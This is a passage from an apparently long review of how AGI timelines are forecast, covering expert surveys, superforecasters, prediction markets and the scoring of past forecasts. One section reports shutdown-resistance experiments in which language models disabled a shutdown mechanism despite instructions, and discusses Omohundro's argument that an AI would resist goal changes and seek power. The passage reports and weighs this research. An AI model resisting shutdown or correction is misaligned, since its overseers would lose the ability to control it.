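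The philosopher David Thorstad attacks that kind of assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use economics to make a similar case for the sceptics. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so an economy must double its research effort in that time to keep up the same pace.

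These are good reasons to reject "unquestionably". They don't show that an explosion is impossible, because AI could increase research effort far faster than people ever have. Whether that would be enough depends on rates, which the models of AI research are meant to estimate.

Good's argument implies that AI progress should speed up as AI does more of the research, which can be tested. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace fits this prediction, though other causes might explain part of the speedup. But Thorstad could accept that result, because a burst of progress that later fades would also begin with a speedup. A better test will be whether the gains from each new generation of AI researchers shrink.

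### Drives that an AI could have, or would have

Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* is about what advanced AI would want. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, he imagined a superintelligent chess computer programmed only to play well. It would still try to improve and protect itself, keep anyone from changing its goal, and acquire resources and power, because all of these would help it win.

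The paper separates a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design could develop such drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. It supports the weak claim well, since each step makes the AI better at what it was built to do. It first tests the strong claim with people as a counterexample, since many turn down powerful careers and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who holds the strong claim has to explain why AIs would be different, or why those people would change if they became superintelligent.

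Omohundro relied on a theorem about rational choice. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader could keep charging it a cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers until it had no money left. An agent can avoid such traps by giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and always choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro inferred that AIs would turn themselves into agents of this kind.

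Armstrong and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that other agents can be exploited, not that they will want to change. People have inconsistent preferences and sometimes buy useless extended warranties, but they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI might also decide that changing was too risky, because it could permanently lose any values it failed to include in its new goal. The pressure to change would be strongest in a competitive environment with many traders looking for agents to exploit. Even then, an AI that wanted more resources would be dangerous only if it was willing to sacrifice other things, such as people's lives, to get them.

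Experiments have begun to test parts of this. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave 13 models simple tasks on a computer and warned them that it would shut down before they had finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The highest rate was 97%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the model not to interfere.

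This supports the weak claim, because a model given only a dull task sometimes resisted being switched off. It is poor support for the strong claim. The rates of resistance differed widely between models and changed with the wording and position of the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once they made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, so its earlier resistance looks more like confusion over conflicting instructions than a drive to survive. Neither experiment involved a system that could gain much by seeking power, the case that worried Omohundro.

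Omohundro's argument may be most useful as an idealised model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that designers could explain how their AI differs from his simplified agent and whether those differences make it safer.

### Why there is seldom a date

None of these arguments includes a rate of progress, so you can't calculate a year from a premise such as "a machine could design a better machine". Chalmers was open about this, and defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades.

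Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists as failed. He based the date on his own judgment of how fast the technology would develop, not on his argument about the explosion, so the failure hardly affects that argument. Dates attached to philosophical arguments usually don't follow from the premises, so readers have reason to check whether a particular date does.

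AGI is even harder to forecast if it needs new ideas. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work and resources will reliably reach the goal, from "insight", which requires someone to think of something unexpected. Project managers can often estimate grind. To show how much harder insight is to predict, Armstrong and colleagues ask how anyone would forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If building AGI takes that kind of insight, any forecast of its date needs a much wider range.

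AI itself may blur the distinction between insight and grind. If companies can produce insights by running AI models for longer, the arrival of some insights should be easier to forecast from computing power. That forecast would rest on a causal argument, which would need evidence on how the rate of discoveries grows with the computing power used.

### Long chains and events without precedent

Empiricists distrust forecasting by philosophical argument. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that only experience can teach us what causes what. In his essay "Of Commerce" he warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. The risk of error grows with each uncertain step, and people who have spent years with an argument tend to forget how many steps it has. If an argument has eight independent premises and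 each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 43%.

The usual reply is that a first-time event, such as an intelligence explosion, has no past cases to count, and waiting to observe one would defeat the purpose of forecasting it. Someone who dismisses the possibility is also relying on an argument: that the future will resemble the past, which Hume himself thought reason could never prove. The 43% is a fair warning about one argument for a conclusion, but other arguments may also support it. The doubts apply equally to arguments that something is impossible. Lucas's argument was also a long chain, and Dreyfus had many observations behind his claim that the boundary was near.

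Both sides are partly right, and the atomic bomb suggests how to reconcile them. Before July 1945 there had been no nuclear explosions to count, but physicists had measured how uranium splits and how many neutrons it releases, so they had tested many of the premises behind their forecast. The shutdown experiments are an early attempt to test the premises of arguments about AI drives. A forecaster can check which premises of an argument somebody has tested, and should put less weight on the conclusion when it depends mostly on untested ones.

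Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that disputes about AI's future are more philosophical than the participants admit. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two sides disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini think that none of these questions can be settled by scientific proof.

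This is convincing about whether a machine is really intelligent, but a forecaster can often avoid that question. Someone who predicts that AI will do 90% of an engineer's job doesn't need to know whether it understands the code. The growth question is partly empirical, though early data can mislead. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but levels off at 1,000. After five years they are 32 and 31, and after ten they are 1,024 and 506.

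That is roughly the disagreement between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data but thinks the curves will flatten. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil says they differ only over when the curves will flatten. The ceiling is also hard to guess. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. More data will eventually settle arguments like this one, though possibly too late to be much use.

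It is harder to use evidence to decide how far ahead to forecast. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted anything longer, while Kurzweil extends his curves back to the Big Bang. Forecasters can at least say which choice of time span their forecast depends on.

Fisher and Severini also point out that these beliefs can affect the outcome. A company or government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to try to build it first. If enough of them act on that belief, AGI may arrive sooner, even if the philosophical argument that persuaded them was bad.

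## Relying on experts, crowds and company leaders

Most people who act on an AI forecast don't have time to check its premises or rebuild its model. They accept a date because it came from a survey of researchers, a forecasting site or a chief executive. That can be sensible. People trust the weather service without redoing its calculations because it has made the same kind of forecast thousands of times and found out within a day whether each one was right.

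### When experts judge well

Research on expert judgment suggests that the quality of a judgment depends more on the task than on the expert. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed the features of tasks that experts do well and badly, and Armstrong and colleagues used his list to ask how far to trust a predicted date for AGI. The table applies the main features on his list to AGI prediction as of 2026.

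| Experts do well when | Dating AGI |
|---|---|
| They get feedback, preferably quickly | None until AGI arrives |
| The task repeats | It happens once |
| The thing they are judging stays the same | It changes with every new model |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about what AGI is and how close current models are |
| They can break the problem into parts | Possible, but many people who give dates don't |
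| They have objective analysis and decision aids | Some, such as benchmarks and models of computing power |
| People expect some errors | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, thought that only the last condition clearly held. The most serious problem is the lack of feedback on forecasts. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on their other work. They may learn within days that a new training method doesn't work, but someone who said in 2016 that human-level AI would arrive in 2061 may have retired before anyone can check the forecast.

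Experts can make their forecasts more accurate by predicting intermediate steps or by spelling out their reasoning as a model. When researchers turned experts' own criteria into a simple formula, the formula often predicted better than the experts did. This is a reason to ask an expert for a model as well as a date, though much of the evidence comes from repeated tasks, such as diagnosing patients.

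A forecast based on a model still relies on authority. Someone who expects AI in the year computers match the brain's computing power can calculate that year from chip prices, but the claim that this much computing power is enough for AI remains a personal judgment.

### Four experts and a summer

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth workshop. They wanted ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over a summer.

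Their credentials were excellent. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, Minsky had worked extensively with neural networks, and McCarthy was a mathematician who studied how thinking works. Armstrong and colleagues also find the proposal careful. The four men split the problem into parts, suggested simple models for some of them and recognised that a machine couldn't just search through every possibility. At the time, their estimate would have looked like the most reliable one available.

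All the tasks were far harder than the organisers expected. Their promise of one significant advance in a summer is vague enough to defend if read literally, but machines took more than sixty years to use language well.

The four had received a lot of feedback on programming computers, which was a different task. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could manage, so it was natural to assume that understanding English, which any child can do, would be easier. Rochester's machine had only about nine kilobytes of memory. Expecting such computers to think meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no apparent background in AI, gave a better forecast of the following decade.

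### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala looked for the same problem in a larger set of predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one, and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

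The predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding the few after 2100. Over a third put AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That distance is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important, yet nobody will check the prediction soon. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, as only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

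These figures are less precise than they look. Armstrong had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range, with a midpoint of 15 years, or an end date. Some of the spread also arises because people made their predictions in different years. If one person a year from 1950 to 2012 had said "in 20 years", the predicted dates would have a standard deviation of about 18 years, even though everyone gave the same forecast.

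Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, came from a mistaken comparison of 62 supposedly expert predictions with 33 supposedly non-expert ones. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, found that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. The 62 were predictions labelled as resting on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument, and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

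People who published dates for AI disagreed widely and tended to choose dates a comfortable distance in the future, which is reason enough to distrust any one person's date. But the data don't show that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

### Whom a survey asks

People who publish predictions may be unusual. Researchers can instead ask a chosen group the same question at the same time, though the choice of group affects the answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science.

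| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| The Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, but the overall median was 2040 because people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies. The average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and one answer of 5000 among 170 raises the average by about 17 years, so surveys usually report medians.

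People who think the question is silly may not answer it. Dreyfus, who had spoken at the first conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether the remaining non-respondents would have given later dates. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions.

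A poll at the Dartmouth workshop's fiftieth anniversary in 2006 had produced very different results. The question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". The respondents were different people, and "every other aspect of human intelligence" is also a much more demanding standard than "most human professions".

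### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the organization pays participants and keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk have less reason to sign up or stay away.

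The response rate was 15%, which is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so a higher response rate might have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

The surveys' main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year given for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the late-2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

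The 2016 and 2022 medians are nearly identical, but some forecasts changed in between. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which researchers it hadn't contacted before also gave a combined forecast of 2060 for AGI. But when some of the people who had answered in 2016 were asked again, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

Even calculating the median requires judgment. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst has to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

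### 2047 or 2116

In 2023, AI Impacts asked other respondents when all human occupations would become fully automatable. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. In 2022, the gap was 104 years.

Differences between the two groups can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random. The events themselves can't explain it either. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. If anything, full automation should become possible first, since some tasks aren't part of any job. The question was only about whether occupations could be automated, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date also requires economic deployment. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast "makes no sense".

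Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from how people respond to the wording. Someone asked about occupations may think of a surgeon or a judge, while someone asked about "every task" may think of smaller, tidier pieces of work. If researchers noticed that one event implies the other and settled on a single year, at least one of the two medians would be 34 or more years away from it, whichever year they chose.

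Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can also move the median by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts, for example, asks some people how likely the event is by certain years and others in which year it reaches a certain probability. Readers need to see the question to judge whether a survey's date is early or late.

AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the dates are highly reliable. It defends the surveys as evidence of what researchers believe, which is useful for answering the claim that no serious researcher expects AGI this century or worries about it.

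### What the 2026 panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a fixed panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the June results, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The definition of AGI had two parts:

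- a commercially available AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated the year, assuming it would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

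People will drop the condition and quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the experts' medians together gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

Asking what the panel will agree on makes a question easier to settle, but it can cause confusion. In a summary of an earlier round, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) writes that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say that events best matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that this share would be 23% would see no chance of a majority choosing that scenario. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

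### Superforecasters, crowds and markets

Superforecasters have a long record of scored forecasts, which AI researchers lack. But most of the questions in that record were settled within months, and superforecasters may know little about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

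Superforecasters' views have also changed a lot. In the 2022 tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. The 2026 panel's medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Transformative AI is harder to reach than AGI because it requires an economic upheaval as well as capable machines, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question. Sarma and colleagues report that its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Crowd forecasts react much faster than annual surveys, and individual errors partly cancel out. But the site needs criteria that somebody can check, so its definition of AGI is narrower and probably easier to meet than most people's.

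A shift of 37 years in six years is also worrying because forecasters who use all the available information shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that each one was too small, though a series of real surprises would look the same.

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money, but this works poorly over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and you think the chance is 50%. If you could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 31 cents to you. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think you put the chance at about 31%. Someone who expects AGI to make money nearly worthless has even less reason to buy.

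### Company leaders and their staff

Wladawsky-Berger reports that leaders of frontier AI companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than the expert panel did. These leaders see unreleased models and know how much of the research AI already does. They also need to attract investors and recruits, who are more likely to back or join a company that seems close to a major breakthrough.

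Inside knowledge is most useful for the near future, because a chief executive may have already seen the model that customers will get in six months. When Todd scored recent forecasts, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but that record covers just 18 months.

Leaders are also forecasting their own projects. Armstrong and colleagues note that managers estimate a project's length quite well as long as they aren't directly involved in it. Chief executives of AI companies are directly involved in theirs. The dates they announce are also often partly targets for their staff.

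The gap between insiders and outsiders extends beyond chief executives. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded, but only 39% of American adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of these staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could handle at least four fifths of their own job by then.

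Some of this difference may well come from knowledge. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that it cuts the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less, so the two groups are partly describing different experiences. But people who expect little from AI are also less likely to take a job at Anthropic, and those who work there have careers and often money tied to its success. The survey can't separate these explanations.

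### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were statistically close to skilled human forecasters on general questions, such as whether a bill will pass or a price will rise. A typical system searches the news, asks a language model for several forecasts and combines them. Researchers have to test it on events that happened after the model's training, because otherwise the training data may contain the answers.

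"Statistically close" means a test couldn't clearly separate the two, either because they are equally good or because there were too few questions to show a difference. More importantly, a good record on questions that settle within months has the same limits for an AI as for a superforecaster. A language model has also been trained on the surveys, the AI Futures Project's scenarios and the interviews with chief executives. If it gives 2033 for AGI, it may be repeating those sources, so its answer adds little to them.

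One clear advantage of AI systems over survey respondents is that you can ask them the same question in twenty different wordings and see how much the answer changes. A survey would need a separate group of people for each wording.

### How to defer

The first thing to check is the person's record on similar questions. A record of forecasting AI benchmarks a year ahead is very useful for judging a forecast of next year's benchmarks, less useful for a forecast of when AI will automate research, and of very little use for a forecast of unemployment in 2045. Armstrong and Sotala also give credit to experts who make clear predictions that could fail, stay close to the evidence and aren't rigid about theory. These signs are weaker than a record, because the reader has to judge whether an expert shows them, and there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between experts who disagree.

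The next step is to look at the reasons for the forecast. If it comes with a model or a list of assumptions, you can check the parts you understand. Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that somebody else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If it then seems less convincing, you were relying on the author's name.

An institution's name can mislead in the same way. Language models drafted most of RAND's review by Sarma and colleagues, with people directing and checking them. One passage presents the results of the 2023 survey, which asked about every task, under Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition, "most human professions". Reading the original survey question takes a few minutes and catches mistakes like this.

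The weight a statement deserves also depends on what the forecaster gains from being believed. A forecaster with something to gain can still be right, but statements against their own interest are stronger evidence. When a company leader says that progress is slower than hoped, that is better evidence than a promise that AGI is near, because the admission goes against the company's interests.

Finally, find out whether the sources are independent. If each forecast is typically off by σ years and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is typically off by

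σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 10 years, averaging 25 forecasters with independent errors reduces it to 2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 forecasters reduces it only to 7.2 years, and averaging a million reduces it to 7.1. Sarma and colleagues find the move towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models, which they call independent methods. But the people behind all three saw ChatGPT and many of the same charts, so their agreement is some evidence, but less than three separate confirmations would be.

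### When to overrule the experts

Someone whose model of AI progress predicts AGI in 2032 may then read that the expert median is 2050. The case for keeping 2032 is that predicting when AGI will arrive meets so few of Shanteau's conditions that experts have no proven skill to defer to. The experts may also have given the question little thought, since the whole AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves a minute or two for each date. A model at least has assumptions that people can inspect and correct.

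On the other hand, the modeller has no proven skill at forecasting AI either, and a model looks more convincing to whoever built it. Some experts will have considered the same argument and rejected it for reasons the modeller hasn't heard. People who choose to model AGI timelines also tend to believe already that AGI is close.

Disagreeing with experts is easier to justify if you can name something they didn't know. The 2026 panel finished in May, six months before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace, so that estimate is a specific reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel did. The argument for an intelligence explosion is a much weaker reason, even if you find it persuasive, because Good published it in 1965 and most of the panel have probably come across it.

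It is harder to say how much sooner, because the panel might not have changed its forecast much. Over the nine months to May 2026, a period of rapid progress, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The AI Futures Project reacted to METR's report by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That forecast isn't directly comparable with the panel's 2050, because such an AI might not master other fields quickly, as Tadepalli argued. Anyone who rejects the panel's forecast on the basis of METR's report also needs a view on how long mastering those fields would take.

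## Which forecasts have come true

The track record of each kind of forecast can help readers decide whether to trust a panel's date over a model's. Judging that record requires forecasts precise enough to check against what happened, and a fair way to score them.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the outcomes and the forecaster's probabilities. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

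Under this rule, you minimize your expected penalty by reporting the probability you believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely, your expected penalty is 0.21 if you say so and 0.30 if you say it is certain. Statisticians call such a rule "proper". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that some forecasting exercises used rules without this property.

A reader can check numerical forecasts by counting how often the result fell inside the stated range. About eight in ten results should fall inside a good forecaster's 80% ranges. In his October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd found that the results of three of his own five forecasts had fallen inside his ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time, so five forecasts are too few to show much. A forecaster can also score well on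 this test by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in tournaments, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the same figure for Metaculus users on AI questions in 2019. The two groups answered different questions, so the match doesn't mean they were equally good. Comparing forecasters with a naive baseline, such as assuming nothing will change or extending the latest trend, is more useful. A forecaster who scores 0.07 has done poorly if the baseline scores 0.05 on the same questions.

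### Older technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. But in computing and communication, about 80% were correct.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods directly. The research was part of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project checked 310 forecasts in its first round. In a larger second round, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055.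 They looked at whether each predicted event had happened and how close it came to the predicted date.

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts, including the type of technology and the kind of publication, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

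The forecasters chose their own methods, though, which weakens the comparison. They could extend a trend only where someone had measured one, and the things people measure may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as a baseline. He commissioned a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from the results. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected automation to progress by 2000 from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and people could still disagree about whether that happened.

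### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a better comparison between groups because everyone answered the same questions. This is the tournament whose answers moved the date in Cotra's model to about 2090. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have been settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

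| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. But better language models caused all four results, so this is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

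Sarma and colleagues describe a smaller, earlier contest, tracked by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.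 Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it.

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Assuming no change works well for forecasting the use of nuclear weapons, for example, but very badly for forecasting AI benchmarks.

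### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly recruited by the newsletter AI Digest, predicted where AI would stand a year later. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
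|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, small real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

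The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but respondents were somewhat lucky with timing. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and while it was open OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher numbers.

The revenue forecast was the biggest miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and their forecasts were based partly on an outdated starting figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

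Todd joined an expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had expected even slower progress. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was also above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year before the deadline.

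Todd blames two mistakes. He often set his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and he thought in percentage points even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Using log-odds fixes the second mistake but not the first. A log-odds line from 2% on FrontierMath before o3 to 40% a year later reaches 96% at the end of 2026. A line from o3's 24% instead reaches 58%. Nobody could have drawn either line until months after Todd's forecast, and choosing between them would have required judging whether o3 was a one-off jump.

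In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

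A horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, or to 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. The panel's answers were therefore almost exactly what the old trend implied, whether or not anyone calculated it. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. The experts also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 to eight hours in four years would take only about one doubling every three years, so they were predicting a drastic slowdown, perhaps without noticing.

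Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may turn out too high, which would make it his one overoptimistic forecast. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

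Overall, Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders overestimated it. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months, up to three times as long as promised.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, contains many dated numbers that can be compared with events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace of change in these quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace.

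In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027.

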